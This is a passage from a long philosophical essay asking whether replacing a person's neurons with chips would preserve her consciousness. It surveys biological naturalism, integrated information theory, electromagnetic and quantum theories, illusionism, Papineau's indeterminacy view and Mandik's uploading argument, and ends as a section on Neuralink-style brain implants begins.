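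Metabolism involves free energy too, in the physicist's sense of energy available to do work. Seth suggests that minimizing free energy in metabolism and minimizing it in perception are, in some physical sense, the same thing. If he is right, a chip that computed a neuron's predictions without keeping itself alive would leave out part of the process that makes up experience.

He acknowledges that others dispute this equivalence and separates two claims. The weaker claim is that we can't understand human experience without understanding that we are living bodies. The evidence about emotion and bodily regulation supports this quite well, but it could be true even if a machine could also have experiences. The stronger claim is that experience requires a living substrate, which depends much more heavily on the link between prediction and metabolism.

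In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2025) accepts that biology matters but thinks Seth relies on the wrong part of it. A male funnel-web spider spends almost his whole life in a den. Staying there minimizes surprise, but he has to leave to mate because no female will come to him. A coral releases its eggs or sperm into the sea and never finds out whether it chose the right moment, so good timing can't make its future sensations more predictable. Seth has answered similar objections by saying that organisms must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a way of keeping things the same. His cases don't undermine Seth's account of perception, but they weaken the wider claim that living things act to reduce surprise, which Seth uses to connect perception to life.

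### Godfrey-Smith on brain rhythms

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith aimed to ground experience in cognitive processes that are part of a living metabolism. He has since concentrated on the brain's electrical rhythms. *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (Godfrey-Smith 2026) distinguishes two kinds of brain activity. The first is network activity, in which neurons fire and pass chemical signals to one another. A computer can reproduce this fairly easily. The second is slower, more diffuse oscillation, in which charged particles move back and forth across the membranes of very many cells. The two influence each other but are partly distinct.

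These rhythms change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention, in flies, bees and octopuses as well as in people. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) describes an experiment by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues, who showed flies a large and a small object flickering at different rates. Each fly's brain activity reflected the flicker of the object it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object, but they attended to the smaller one more often after the researchers activated a reward circuit to make it attractive. The smaller object's flicker and the fly's own beta oscillations, roughly 20 to 30 cycles per second, then became synchronised.

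The experiment shows that the rhythms follow attention closely, but not that they produce it. Some evidence from people is more direct. They did better at memory tasks when researchers used a device on the scalp to make one slow rhythm more synchronized. Neither attention nor memory is the same as experience, though, and many neuroscientists regard the rhythms as a by-product, like the hum of an old computer. Godfrey-Smith stresses that the field is unsettled, and he adds a more speculative argument from ordinary life. At any moment your experience combines what you are looking at with your mood, energy and how your body feels, and he thinks a large-scale rhythm shaped by many influences at once is the right sort of thing to explain that.

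A programmer could simulate these rhythms, but the computer would then calculate descriptions of oscillations without itself oscillating in that way. He thinks artificial hardware could have such rhythms, perhaps without being alive, if its nodes had something like cell membranes and its shape affected how the rhythms persisted.

Unlike Searle, Godfrey-Smith denies that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, yet differ in consciousness. He rejects the replacement argument because he doubts that the patient's chips would do the same things as her neurons. Small differences would build up as surgeons replaced more neurons, and her experience could change "first a little, then a lot", along with details of her behaviour. He therefore doesn't have to accept that someone like Joe could exist, whose experience fades while his behaviour stays the same.

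### Block and the biology behind a function

Ned Block accepts, for the sake of argument, that chips could preserve a person's behaviour completely, but thinks her experience might still change. In his view, two systems can perform the same function by different physical means, and experience may depend on the means. Godfrey-Smith reports Block's suggestion that experience might depend on the way nervous systems keep switching between electrical and chemical signalling. An electrical pulse travels along a neuron and releases chemicals that alter the electrical state of the next neuron.

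In Chalmers's scenario this switching disappears inside the growing region of chips, even though the surviving neurons receive the same signals as ever.

Godfrey-Smith points out that evolution may have had few workable alternatives to this switching. A brain that only broadcast chemicals would be slow, and a purely electrical one might find it hard to rewire itself through experience. If that is why brains work this way, then conscious animals all have the switching because a fast brain that learns requires it, so its presence in all of them is no particular reason to think conscious experience requires it.

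Block also objects that the replacement argument begs the question. If experience depends on the substrate, it changes during the replacement, whatever the patient says. This objection succeeds against anyone who treats her unchanged behaviour as proof that her experience hasn't changed. But Block still has to accept that someone like Joe is possible, and he does, because he distrusts introspection in these circumstances.

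### Biological computationalism

Biological computationalists agree with functionalists that the brain computes, but they think its computations can't be separated from living material. Milinkovic and Aru, in *On biological and artificial consciousness*, emphasize dynamics that span several scales at once. Events at a receptor affect activity across the whole brain, so a model of only one level may miss what sustains consciousness. Seth discusses similar proposals, including Gualtiero Piccinini's view that neurons compute with a mixture of continuous and discrete signals. This would make their computations depend more on the substrate than those of ordinary artificial neural networks do.

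Seth also argues from what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, which can't outlive the hardware it runs on. Ordinary software can move between machines because computers use energy to correct errors, so that every 1 stays a 1. Brains use very little energy, so Seth infers that any computations they perform are probably mortal. This is a reason to doubt that anyone could move a mind out of a brain like a file. But it doesn't show that experience depends on the features that make the computation mortal, since those features may only save energy.

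A function can depend on the material that performs it even when that material isn't alive. Seth describes work by Adrian Thompson, who used an evolutionary algorithm to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits relied on where their components sat relative to the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures, so their functions could not have been moved freely to other hardware.

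### Replacing 1, 50 and 100 per cent of the cortex

None of these writers predicts what replacing a particular fraction of the cortex would do. The table shows what their views imply if surgeons use ordinary digital chips and leave the rest of the brain and body alive.

| View | 1% replaced | 50% replaced | 100% replaced | What might preserve experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Little change | Experience may shrink while behaviour stays the same | No experience if the chips lack the brain's causal powers | Anything with equal causal powers |
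| Seth, stronger claim | Living tissue still supports nearly all experience | Much experience lost or altered | At most what the living brainstem and body can support | Living parts, not necessarily carbon-based |
| Godfrey-Smith | Slight changes in experience and behaviour | Larger changes in both as the rhythms weaken | Probably no experience, and some differences in behaviour | Hardware with similar rhythms of its own |
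| Block's suggestion | Little change | Experience may fade while behaviour stays the same | Experience may be absent despite normal behaviour | Parts that switch between electrical and chemical signalling |
| Biological computationalism | Little change | Losses where the chips break the links between scales | Probably no experience | Parts that carry out the same multi-scale process |

The effect may depend more on which part of the cortex the surgeons replace than on how much. If the one per cent they replaced included most of the tissue for seeing colour, the patient could lose her experience of colour while keeping nearly everything else. The outcome of the last stage is also unclear, because she would still have a living brainstem. She might still have some faint experience if Seth is right about a basic feeling of being alive, but we can't tell from his theory whether that feeling would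 survive without a living cortex.

Neuromorphic chips imitate some physical features of nervous tissue, for instance by communicating in spikes or using continuously varying voltages. They could satisfy biological computationalists if they reproduced the right dynamics, and Godfrey-Smith if they generated the right rhythms. They would meet Seth's stronger requirement only if they also sustained themselves as living things do. Replacing a person's cells with healthy living neurons would avoid the problem on all five views, if the neurons connected and behaved properly. That would suit a patient with a brain disease, but it would do much less for someone hoping to escape ageing or think at the speed of a machine, since the new neurons would have the limits of the old ones.

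### Whether life is required or only happens to be present

Every creature we confidently regard as conscious is alive, but these creatures have much else in common, so this doesn't show that life is necessary. The philosopher Schwitzgebel, in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025) and related posts, explains why it is hard to tell which shared features matter. Suppose scientists found that some feature X always goes with consciousness in humans. Humans also have a metabolism, animal drives and an evolutionary history, and nobody can remove these one at a time to see which of them X depends on. Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, argues that many views linking biology closely to consciousness don't establish what he calls the biological requirement, the link that matters most for whether AI could be conscious. Seth's weaker claim, for example, could be true even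 if consciousness doesn't require life.

Seth replies that his view is at least no more speculative than computational functionalism, because all known conscious beings are alive. This is a fair answer to people who treat functionalism as the default, since they have no confirmed case of a conscious machine, but it gives no reason to prefer his view. His better reply is that features of life might explain features of experience, as bodily regulation might explain why emotions feel good or bad. If such explanations kept succeeding, the link between life and consciousness would look less like a coincidence. They would still have to show why a non-living system that regulated itself in the same way would feel nothing, which none has done so far.

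Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, doubts that the properties Seth lists are unique to life. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle in AI, and neuromorphic machines run on continuous dynamics with fine timing. Biological naturalists can either accept that machines with these properties might be conscious, in which case life may not be required, or keep moving the requirement to whatever machines still lack. Kleiner suggests defining the view instead as the claim that no formal description captures what makes organisms conscious. Since engineers presumably need such a description to build anything, they could not make a machine conscious by design. This definition avoids the dilemma but gives no reason to believe that consciousness can't be formally described. Seth can avoid the dilemma more simply by maintaining that consciousness requires self-production,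 which present-day machines lack, and accepting that an artificial system that really produced itself would be alive.

Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, challenges those who think a machine could match a conscious animal in every broad ability and still feel nothing. Their view implies that consciousness makes no difference to learning, language or planning, and he thinks they need to argue for this. The challenge applies to Searle and, at times, to Block. It applies less to Godfrey-Smith, because he expects a system that loses consciousness to differ in what it does.

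Schwitzgebel also argues that the universe probably contains many species that build cities and hold conversations, some with bodies very unlike ours, and that it would be a suspicious coincidence if only those with our chemistry were conscious. This counts strongly against the view that experience requires carbon or human-style neurons. It has less force against Seth, who already allows that life with a different chemistry could be conscious. Aliens that evolved would presumably be alive, so even if all of them were conscious, the patient would learn little about whether her chips could support consciousness.

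## The case that consciousness depends on physical causal structure or fields

Someone can doubt that computation is enough for experience without thinking that life is required. Integrated information theory (IIT), devised by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts affect one another. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, the properties that matter on this theory are neither computational nor distinctively biological. Other theorists tie consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field or to quantum events inside neurons. These views differ on what the patient's chips would need, besides sending the right signals, to preserve her experience.

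### From features of experience to Φ

IIT starts from experience and works towards the brain. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) imagine waking from dreamless sleep to see a white wall, a bed and one's own body. The experience exists for the person who has it. It is specific, since the wall looks white rather than another colour. It is a single whole, because nobody experiences the left half of the room separately from the right. It has definite borders, which include the scene ahead but not the wall behind one's head. It has structure, with the body on the bed and the bed in the room. Albantakis and colleagues hold that every possible experience has these five features, and that the physical basis of an experience must have matching features in its causes and effects.

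A critic can accept the five features and still ask why a unified experience needs a physically unified basis. Albantakis and colleagues call the step from experience to its physical basis an "inference to a good explanation", so they don't present it as a proof.

To find out whether a set of parts forms a whole, a theorist compares it with a version in which noise replaces the signals on some of its links. Let *p* be the probability that the parts' present state leads to a particular next state, and *q* the same probability after the cut. The cut then costs

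φ = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*)

A matching calculation covers the causes of the present state. How unified the set is depends on the cut that makes the least difference, after adjusting for how many links each cut could sever. If some cut makes no difference, φ is zero and the set is not a whole.

If two switches each copy the other's last position and both are on, both will certainly be on at the next step, so *p* is 1. If noise replaces the signal from the second switch to the first, the first has only an even chance of being on, so *q* is ½. The loss from this cut is 1 × log₂ 2, or 1 bit. No other cut produces a smaller loss, so the pair is a whole.

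In the button-and-lamp circuit, by contrast, part A affects B and C, and B affects C, but neither B nor C affects A. There are no links from B or C to A to cut, so *q* equals *p* and φ is zero. If each tank or transistor counts as one simple part, the plumber's version and the engineer's get the same score, because the calculation doesn't depend on the material.

Overlapping sets of parts can all have some φ, but IIT's exclusion rule allows only the set with the most φ to be conscious. This is meant to match the definite borders of experience. Albantakis and colleagues analysed a six-unit network in which all six units together were nearly as unified as one group of four, but under IIT only the four form a conscious entity, or complex. The same rule selects the scale of the units, which might be molecules, neurons or groups of neurons.

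Φ, the quantity of consciousness, can be calculated only after the complex has been found. Various subsets of the complex have causes and effects within it, and these overlap. Φ is the sum of the φ values of all these causes, effects and overlaps. A large complex can still have a low Φ if its parts are wired in a simple ring.

The theory fits some surprising facts about brains. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) reviews them. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, yet people don't seem to need it for consciousness, and its circuits are modular, with weak links between modules. During some seizures, neurons across large regions fire in sync, which leaves the brain with few distinct states, and consciousness can disappear. These cases suggest that a conscious brain needs both strong links between its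 parts and many distinct states. They are much weaker evidence about a machine that does everything a brain does with different wiring, because every case involves a brain.

### A computer that imitates four units

Albantakis and colleagues describe three circuits that could each run a tollbooth, opening the gate after eight coins. Each circuit has three on-off units and cycles through eight internal states in a fixed order. Because the wiring differs, Φ is 21.01 in the first circuit and 3.64 in the second, while the third splits into two small complexes with little Φ in either. One could object that the circuits differ only in which on-off pattern stands for each coin count. A defender of IIT can reply that the patterns reflect real differences in which unit affects which.

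Chalmers's definition of functional organization includes how each part depends on the others, so he would not count the three tollbooth circuits as isomorphs. His view is therefore compatible with the theory in that case. The two conflict when a computer simulates another system part by part.

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analysed a case small enough to calculate, in which a computer of 117 units simulates a system of four units, P, Q, R and S. Some of the computer's units hold the current states of P, Q, R and S, and others store the rules for what each should do next. A selector circuit combines the two to find the next state, and a clock controls when the computer adopts it. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the original system, but it reproduces the original's sequence of states indefinitely.

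The original four units form one complex, with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay on IIT and free will, gives memory registers and the clock as examples of fragments that have some φ of their own. Findlay and colleagues also had the computer simulate a different four-unit system. The new system's causal structure differed greatly from the original's, but the computer's fragments stayed much the same.

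Under IIT, the computer splits into smaller systems because its signals pass through a few shared components. Grouping its 117 units into four larger ones, to match P, Q, R and S, does not solve this. Marshall and colleagues explain that IIT requires a large unit to be integrated itself, and that the computer's natural units don't match the simulated ones. Chalmers would presumably be satisfied if the four stored states depended on one another in the same way as the originals, whatever route the signals took.

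This result is deduced from IIT, so people who doubt the theory have no reason to accept it. It also concerns a tiny machine, though Marshall and colleagues argue that a larger computer of the same design would fragment too, since its bottlenecks would remain. That seems reasonable for this design, but no one can check it directly for a real computer because the calculation requires searches that are too large.

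### What IIT implies for the patient

Suppose the surgeons send each neuron's work to one shared processor outside the patient's head, and small transmitters deliver the results to the remaining tissue. The tissue still receives all its usual signals, but on IIT the processor's signals come from outside the complex and no longer add to it. In a five-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analysed, permanently fixing one unit in its off position shrank the complex to four units and cut Φ from 10.79 to 3.31. When the unit was off but could still turn on, Φ rose slightly. On IIT, then, even a silent part contributes to the complex if it can affect the other parts.

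The patient would therefore lose experience as the processor took over her brain's functions, while behaving as before. How much she lost at each stage would depend on which functions the surgeons moved first. Advocates of IIT expect the main complex to lie mostly towards the back of the cortex, so the surgeons could probably move the cerebellum's functions to the processor with little effect on her experience.

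Replacement parts that are physically separate and wired like the original tissue could give the opposite result. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) write that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the sense that we are. Neuromorphic hardware is the obvious candidate, but Marshall and colleagues have only proposed to calculate its Φ. Some neuromorphic chips also still share hardware, using one circuit to update many simulated neurons in turn.

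The patient in the original story falls between these two cases, with one chip for each neuron. The chips connect to one another as her neurons did, but each may contain a digital computer. If a chip's internal structure is too fragmented, the chip might not count as a single unit, and copying her old wiring would not be enough to preserve her consciousness. So she would need to know how each chip works inside as well as what signals it sends.

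### Shanahan's objection

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) imagines gradually replacing Tononi's neurons with software without his knowledge. Tiny devices send each neuron's inputs to an external computer and return the computer's outputs. As neighbouring neurons move into the software, their connections move too, which removes the physical feedback that IIT requires for consciousness. The resulting person, whom Shanahan calls Twin Tononi, behaves exactly as Tononi would have. He defends IIT, rejects functionalism and insists that he is conscious.

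Then someone shows the twin a brain scan revealing that his neurons are inactive and that software is producing everything he says. He can distrust the scan, stop claiming to be conscious or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan considers it unreasonable to distrust the scan. He also thinks the twin won't stop claiming to be conscious, because Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch treat their own consciousness as the one thing they know for certain. The twin would therefore have to become a functionalist, and the original Tononi would have to call him a zombie.

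Shanahan adds a switch that can restore the biological neurons. Someone tortures the twin and then switches Tononi back, and Tononi remembers the torture and complains. If IIT is right, the twin felt nothing, but Tononi can still say that the false memories are horrible. Shanahan therefore offers him $10,000 to go through it again, with the memory erased before the switch back. An advocate of IIT should happily accept, yet Shanahan doubts that any would. He is probably right, but a refusal would show only that the advocate is not certain of IIT. Even someone who was 90 per cent sure of it would have good reason to refuse, because if IIT is wrong, the twin might feel the torture.

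Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is harder to answer. A machine could in principle calculate its own Φ and claim to be conscious only if the number was high, but people don't do this. Tononi's claim to be conscious and his twin's come from matching chains of cause and effect, and Shanahan sees no role for Φ in either. He therefore asks why Tononi's claim should count as knowledge and his twin's as a mistake.

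An advocate of IIT can answer that a healthy person's own experience confirms what she reports. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) makes this reply to a related argument and adds that a substituted system would have no such confirmation. *Only what exists can cause* offers a way to argue that Φ plays a causal role. On its account, only an entity that exists for itself can properly cause anything, so a conscious decision really causes a person to raise her hand to ask a question. In a computer, separate fragments merely act on other fragments. Tononi's experience would then cause his claim, but nothing comparable would cause his twin's.

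These replies make IIT consistent, though they already assume much of the theory. They also commit its advocates to the possibility of someone like Joe, who is conscious and rational partway through the operation but badly wrong about his own experience. The patient could not use the replies to check whether she was still conscious in December, because she would say that her experience confirmed her reports whether or not she had any experience.

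*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (Moon and Pae, 2018) reports that Michael Cerullo has also used Chalmers's thought experiments against IIT. In the dancing qualia argument applied to the theory, a switch connects the patient's brain first to a high-Φ circuit and then to a low-Φ one with the same outputs. According to IIT, her experience could change dramatically without her ever remarking on it.

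Moon and Pae also question why consciousness would have evolved if an unconscious system could do everything we do. Marshall and colleagues suggest that evolution favours circuits in which function and integration go together. Their example makes this plausible, since the computer needed 117 units and eight times as many updates to match four integrated units. But this tendency would not protect a patient receiving a replacement, because surgeons don't have to limit units and updates as evolution does.

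### Electromagnetic fields

Johnjoe McFadden, a molecular geneticist, identifies consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field. Every firing neuron disturbs the field around it, and when many fire together these disturbances can add up. Information scattered among separate cells comes together in the field, which McFadden thinks explains why experience is unified. He also holds that the field affects neurons close to firing, and so helps control what we do.

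A replacement chip would then have to generate the right field in the right place and respond to the field around it. Ordinary chips produce fields too, but engineers design the chips so that stray fields don't disturb the calculation. A chip could instead compute how the field would have affected the neuron it replaced and adjust its output accordingly. The patient would then behave normally even though the field that carried her experience had disappeared.

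Experiments on brain tissue show that weak electric fields can alter when neurons fire, which supports part of McFadden's account. But experiments from the 1950s make the field look less important. Karl Lashley, Roger Sperry and their colleagues put metal foil, pins or wires on or into animals' visual cortex to distort its currents, and the animals could still recognize patterns. Defenders can reply that enough of the field survived, or that recognizing patterns doesn't prove the animals' experience was unchanged. The basic difficulty, which remained in 2025 and 2026, is that firing and fields normally change together, so a link between the field and consciousness does not show that the field is what matters.

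### Quantum events in neurons

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that mathematicians can recognize truths that no fixed set of rules could prove, and concludes that human understanding involves something no computer can calculate. Most logicians and philosophers who have examined this argument reject it. Penrose looks for this noncomputable element in quantum physics, where a system can be in a superposition, or combination, of states until it collapses into one of them. He proposes that gravity causes the collapse after a time of roughly ħ/*E*, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *E* measures the gravitational difference between the states. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, suggested that the relevant collapses happen in microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their shape. In their joint theory, each suitably organized collapse is a moment of experience.

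A digital chip that merely calculated the results would leave out the collapses. Even a quantum computer might not be enough, because it would need the kind of collapses Penrose describes, organized as they are in the brain.

Critics doubt that superpositions could last long enough in a warm, wet cell. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that superpositions in microtubules would last about a ten-trillionth of a second, though Hameroff and others disputed his assumptions and calculated much longer times. In 2024, Michael Wiest's group reported that rats given a drug that stabilizes microtubules took about a minute longer to become unresponsive under an anaesthetic. The result fits the theory, but microtubules also have ordinary functions in neurons, such as helping to transport materials, so the drug might have caused the delay without any quantum effect. Supporters were still developing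 the theory in 2025 but had not shown that quantum collapse in microtubules produces experience.

Other quantum proposals are even more speculative. Brownstein (2025) argues in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia* that felt qualities influence which quantum outcomes occur, and that conventional computer circuits may never be conscious. His proposal would require changing the Born rule, which physicists use to calculate the probabilities of quantum outcomes, and no experiment has shown that the rule fails.

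## The view that there is no hidden fact to lose

Functionalists and their opponents disagree about what would keep the patient conscious, but they mostly assume there is a fact about whether she still has experiences in December, even if nobody can discover it. Some philosophers reject that assumption and think that once we know what her brain is made of and how it works, there is no further fact about her experience for her to have lost.

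### Illusionism

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, proposed the name "illusionism" for a position that Dennett had defended since the 1980s. Illusionists hold that our experiences only seem to have qualia. They therefore try to explain why we are so convinced that we have qualia, which Frankish calls the illusion problem, rather than how brains produce them. He compares this to investigating someone who seems to move objects by thought. An investigator could add psychic forces to physics, look for a known force that moves the objects, or find out how the performer does the trick, which is the approach illusionists take to qualia.

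Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, suggests how the illusion might work. When you stub your toe, the injury changes your attention, mood, expectations, heart rate and much else. The brain monitors these reactions and builds a simplified model of them, which leads you to judge that the pain has a simple felt quality beyond all its effects. Dennett compared the result to a computer's desktop, where dragging an icon into a folder moves a file even though there is no little folder inside the machine.

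Chalmers gives one argument for this view, which he finds forceful though he rejects its conclusion. If causes unrelated to UFOs fully explain why people believe in them, we have a reason to discount the belief. Many philosophers who think qualia are non-physical agree that brain processes fully explain what people say about qualia. If so, what people say is not evidence that qualia exist. This argument doesn't apply to someone like Seth, who thinks experience is a biological process and can say that it helps cause our reports. Frankish argues against physicalists who believe in qualia that when something resists physical explanation and can be detected from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is usually that it is an illusion. We can't rule this out by introspection, because we have no second kind of introspection to check the first.

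If illusionists are right, the patient has lost nothing by December. Her chips produce the same reactions to a cold morning, the same monitoring of those reactions and the same conviction that her knee hurts, and there was nothing more to her pain in January. Joe, the partly replaced man at the basketball game, was supposed to see a faded pink while believing that he saw bright red. Illusionists say that Joe has no separate color quality that could have faded. They agree with Chalmers that replacement is safe, but they can't rely on his premise that healthy, rational minds are never badly wrong about their own experience, because they think all of us are always wrong about its nature.

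The obvious objection to illusionists is that they deny something nobody could be wrong about. Galen Strawson, in a passage Frankish quotes, writes that if they are right, "there is no suffering" and no one has ever caused anyone any pain. Searle argues that with consciousness the appearance is the reality, so if it seems to me exactly as if I am having conscious experiences, I am having them. Philosophy Now's *The Illusion of Illusionism* objects to physicalism in general, arguing that nothing about ions crossing membranes accounts for pain, since similar activity occurs in the spinal cord without consciousness.

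Frankish replies that he believes in pain and disputes only what it is, just as Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures. A punch on the nose puts you in a state you dislike very much, and illusionists and their opponents can both point to that state while disagreeing about its nature. He answers Searle that "seems" is ambiguous. If it means having a certain feeling, then seeming to have the feeling and having it are trivially the same. Illusionists mean that the brain represents itself as having the feeling, and that representation could be wrong. As for the spinal cord, an illusionist would expect the difference to lie in what the activity does.

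François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, raises a harder problem about value. He imagines Piotr, who wakes every night to an hour of the worst pain imaginable, can't move or speak, and remembers nothing in the morning. Piotr has a twin whose brain works in the same way but who has no qualia. Kammerer thinks that the twin's hour is also bad, but that it would be an amazing coincidence if it were exactly as bad. Frankish answers that the twin's hour seems milder because we picture it by listing a few functions, whereas we picture Piotr's by recalling our own worst pains. He then reverses the example by taking away Piotr's tension, nausea, fear and wish for relief, and even his belief that he is in pain. The remaining state is supposed to be excruciating, though psychologically it is no different from feeling fine. Frankish can't imagine such a state and sees no reason to think it worse than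 the twin's.

This is good evidence that the reactions make up much of what is bad about pain, but not that they make up all of it. Someone could hold that agony needs both the reactions and the felt quality. *Consciousness ain't all that* defends a more modest position, on which a being's moral standing may depend on how it functions even though phenomenal consciousness is real. If so, other people might owe the patient as much in December as they did in January. That would be a reason to treat her well, but it wouldn't show whether she will still consciously taste her coffee.

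Frankish acknowledges that illusionists have not yet solved the illusion problem. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), his reply to his critics, he grants that we have a powerful intuition that qualia are real, but argues that while neuroscience is still rudimentary, it is rational to distrust that intuition and pursue illusionist research. That may well be sensible for scientists, who can drop a research programme if it fails. But a patient who has her neurons replaced can't get them back, so she needs more confidence in illusionism than researchers need to pursue it.

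Someone who accepts the view still has reason to be careful about implants. Frankish uses "functional" broadly enough to include fine neural detail, provided that the detail makes a causal difference, so normal conversation doesn't show that an implant has preserved a patient's consciousness. If the implant left her complaining about her knee but removed the distraction and the wish for relief, it would have changed her pain. Frankish also thinks consciousness varies along many dimensions and is never simply on or off, so a poor implant would probably change some aspects of her mental life and leave others alone. Researchers could in principle measure all of these changes.

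### Papineau on what "pain" refers to

David Papineau is a materialist who believes that experiences are real and that the problem is with our concepts of them. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, he supposes that scientists find a physical property, P, which is present whenever people report pain and absent whenever they deny it. In humans, P always occurs together with a structural property, S, which depends only on functional organization, so no study of ordinary humans can show whether pain is P or S.

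Even a silicon duplicate, which would have S without P, would not provide a decisive test, because its reports, like the patient's monthly answers, would be the same whether or not it felt anything. Papineau makes the same point about a human being with a silicon prosthesis in place of damaged pain mechanisms.

Papineau concludes that there is no fact about whether pain is P or S, whereas most people would conclude that there is a fact we can't discover. He argues that our concept of pain gets its meaning by tracking human experiences, and P and S always occur together in humans, so nothing has ever tied the concept to one rather than the other. He thinks it would be a mistake to infer that there is no fact from our inability to find out.

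He illustrates this with an example from Block. A community has a word for whale oil, and someone introduces a petroleum product that looks and works the same. The word applies to the new product if it covers anything with that appearance and use, but not if it names a chemical or biological kind. Past usage may never have settled which, and studying the new liquid won't help. This differs from the vagueness of baldness, where the doubt is about where to draw a line. With pain, we are unsure which kind of property we mean, so the doubt remains even when every neuron has been replaced. Mogensen appeals to vagueness about the stages when only some neurons have been replaced.

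In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, Brown and Papineau similarly argue that illusionists and other physicalists differ only in how they choose to make the word "consciousness" precise. When scientists found that heat involves no fluid, they said that caloric, the supposed heat fluid, did not exist. When astronomers found that there were no celestial spheres, they kept the word "star". Brown and Papineau think either group could reasonably have done the opposite. Likewise, physicalists who agree about everything in the brain can say either that consciousness is physical or that it does not exist.

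This view offers little comfort to someone who is frightened. Suppose the patient has the silicon prosthesis, and a dentist is going to drill her tooth tomorrow without an anaesthetic. She wants to know whether it will hurt. It seems that she will either be in agony or not, whatever anyone decides to call it.

Papineau considers the general form of this objection, that consciousness, like a light, is either on or off. He replies that the duplicate definitely feels as it does, "however that is", but that it is unsettled whether its condition is similar enough to ours to count as pain, or as consciousness at all. He thinks we keep demanding an answer because we can't help picturing pain as something over and above P and S. On his view, the patient already knows everything there is to know about what will happen in the dentist's chair, namely that S will occur and P won't.

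Papineau's view is consistent, but it depends on his explanation of why we want a further answer. Robinson, in *Papineau's Conceptual Dualism and the Distinctness Intuition*, argues that Papineau hasn't given the best explanation of why experiences seem distinct from brain states, and offers another that is compatible with dualism. If pain is something beyond a brain state, the patient's question has an answer. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) concludes that Papineau's argument for indeterminacy fails.

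Even if Papineau is right, the patient still has to decide how much to dread S without P. Brown and Papineau make a parallel point about free will. Defining the term doesn't settle whether we should blame people whose decisions follow physical laws, which is a substantial moral question. Likewise, agreeing on whether to call the patient's state "pain" wouldn't settle whether the dentist ought to give her the injection.

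So Papineau's view doesn't imply that an implant is harmless. The patient would lose P, and there would be no fact about whether losing P meant losing her pain, or in the end her consciousness. If she dislikes that prospect, living replacement neurons would again avoid it, because they would preserve both P and S. Papineau points out that there are many structural properties, because we can describe the brain's organization at the level of its physiology, its neurons or its computations. A silicon chip that copied only the computations would keep fewer of the properties that "pain" might refer to than one that copied each neuron in detail.

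### Mandik's metaphysical daring

Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, discusses scan-and-copy uploading, supposing that the scan captures the brain's molecules and that the copy behaves exactly as the person did. He finds the cases for and against surviving it equally compelling and suspects neither side can win, though he doesn't argue that the worry is confused. He therefore asks what would become of people who bet on surviving and people who refuse.

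He calls the willingness to make this bet "metaphysical daring." The less a copy resembles you, the more daring it takes to regard it as you. Trusting a molecular emulation takes some daring, and trusting a program pieced together from your social media posts takes much more.

To avoid assuming that uploads have minds, Mandik introduces the term "quasi-belief" for any state that plays the causal role of a belief, whether or not it is a real belief. Mary has the quasi-belief that she can survive as a backup, so she makes backups, which inherit the quasi-belief and make more. Bob thinks a backup would not be him, so he makes none and can be in only one place when a disaster happens. After enough disasters, Bob will be gone and many of Mary's copies will remain.

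People who require less detail in a copy can also store more copies. Mandik cites Moravec's estimate that a human brain holds about 10¹⁵ bits. He also cites Martine Rothblatt's proposal that a one-terabyte file (8 × 10¹² bits) of someone's mannerisms, memories and beliefs would be enough. The space for one of Moravec's brains would hold 125 of Rothblatt's files.

None of this shows who is conscious. Mary's copies would multiply just as fast if they felt nothing, because the argument needs only their quasi-beliefs and what these cause them to do. Pressure to save storage might even favor copies without experience, if experience depends on detail that a copy can do without. Mandik himself says that we can assess the belief's value separately from its truth. He ends by remarking that the victors may be able "to rewrite metaphysics", but winning would not make their beliefs true.

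It is also unclear why anyone alive today should care how widely her quasi-beliefs spread. Mandik replies that people already care, reasonably, about things that will outlast them, such as their children, their adopted children's children, their intellectual work, their species or a team they support. An upload enthusiast might care about digital descendants in the same way. The comparison with intellectual work is fair, since a novelist can want her book to last without thinking that it feels anything. The comparison with children is weaker, because parents want their children's lives to go well for the children, and this wish makes little sense for descendants who have no conscious experience.

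The argument has little force for someone choosing an implant, because Mary's advantage comes from having many copies in many places, and an implant makes no copies. If the implant also recorded the person's brain well enough to restore them later, they might gain the advantage Mandik describes, but they still would not know whether the restored version would experience anything.

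## Brain implants that leave the conscious person as a passenger

Someone who attaches an AI to her brain will probably stay conscious, whichever theory of consciousness is right. But she may become a passenger, with the AI doing most of the thinking or acting.

### The case for merging

Elon Musk founded the brain implant company Neuralink in 2016. At a company event in July 2019, he said that people would be left behind even if AI turned out to be benign. He hoped that with a fast enough link between brain and machine, "we can actually go along for the ride", Verdict reported.

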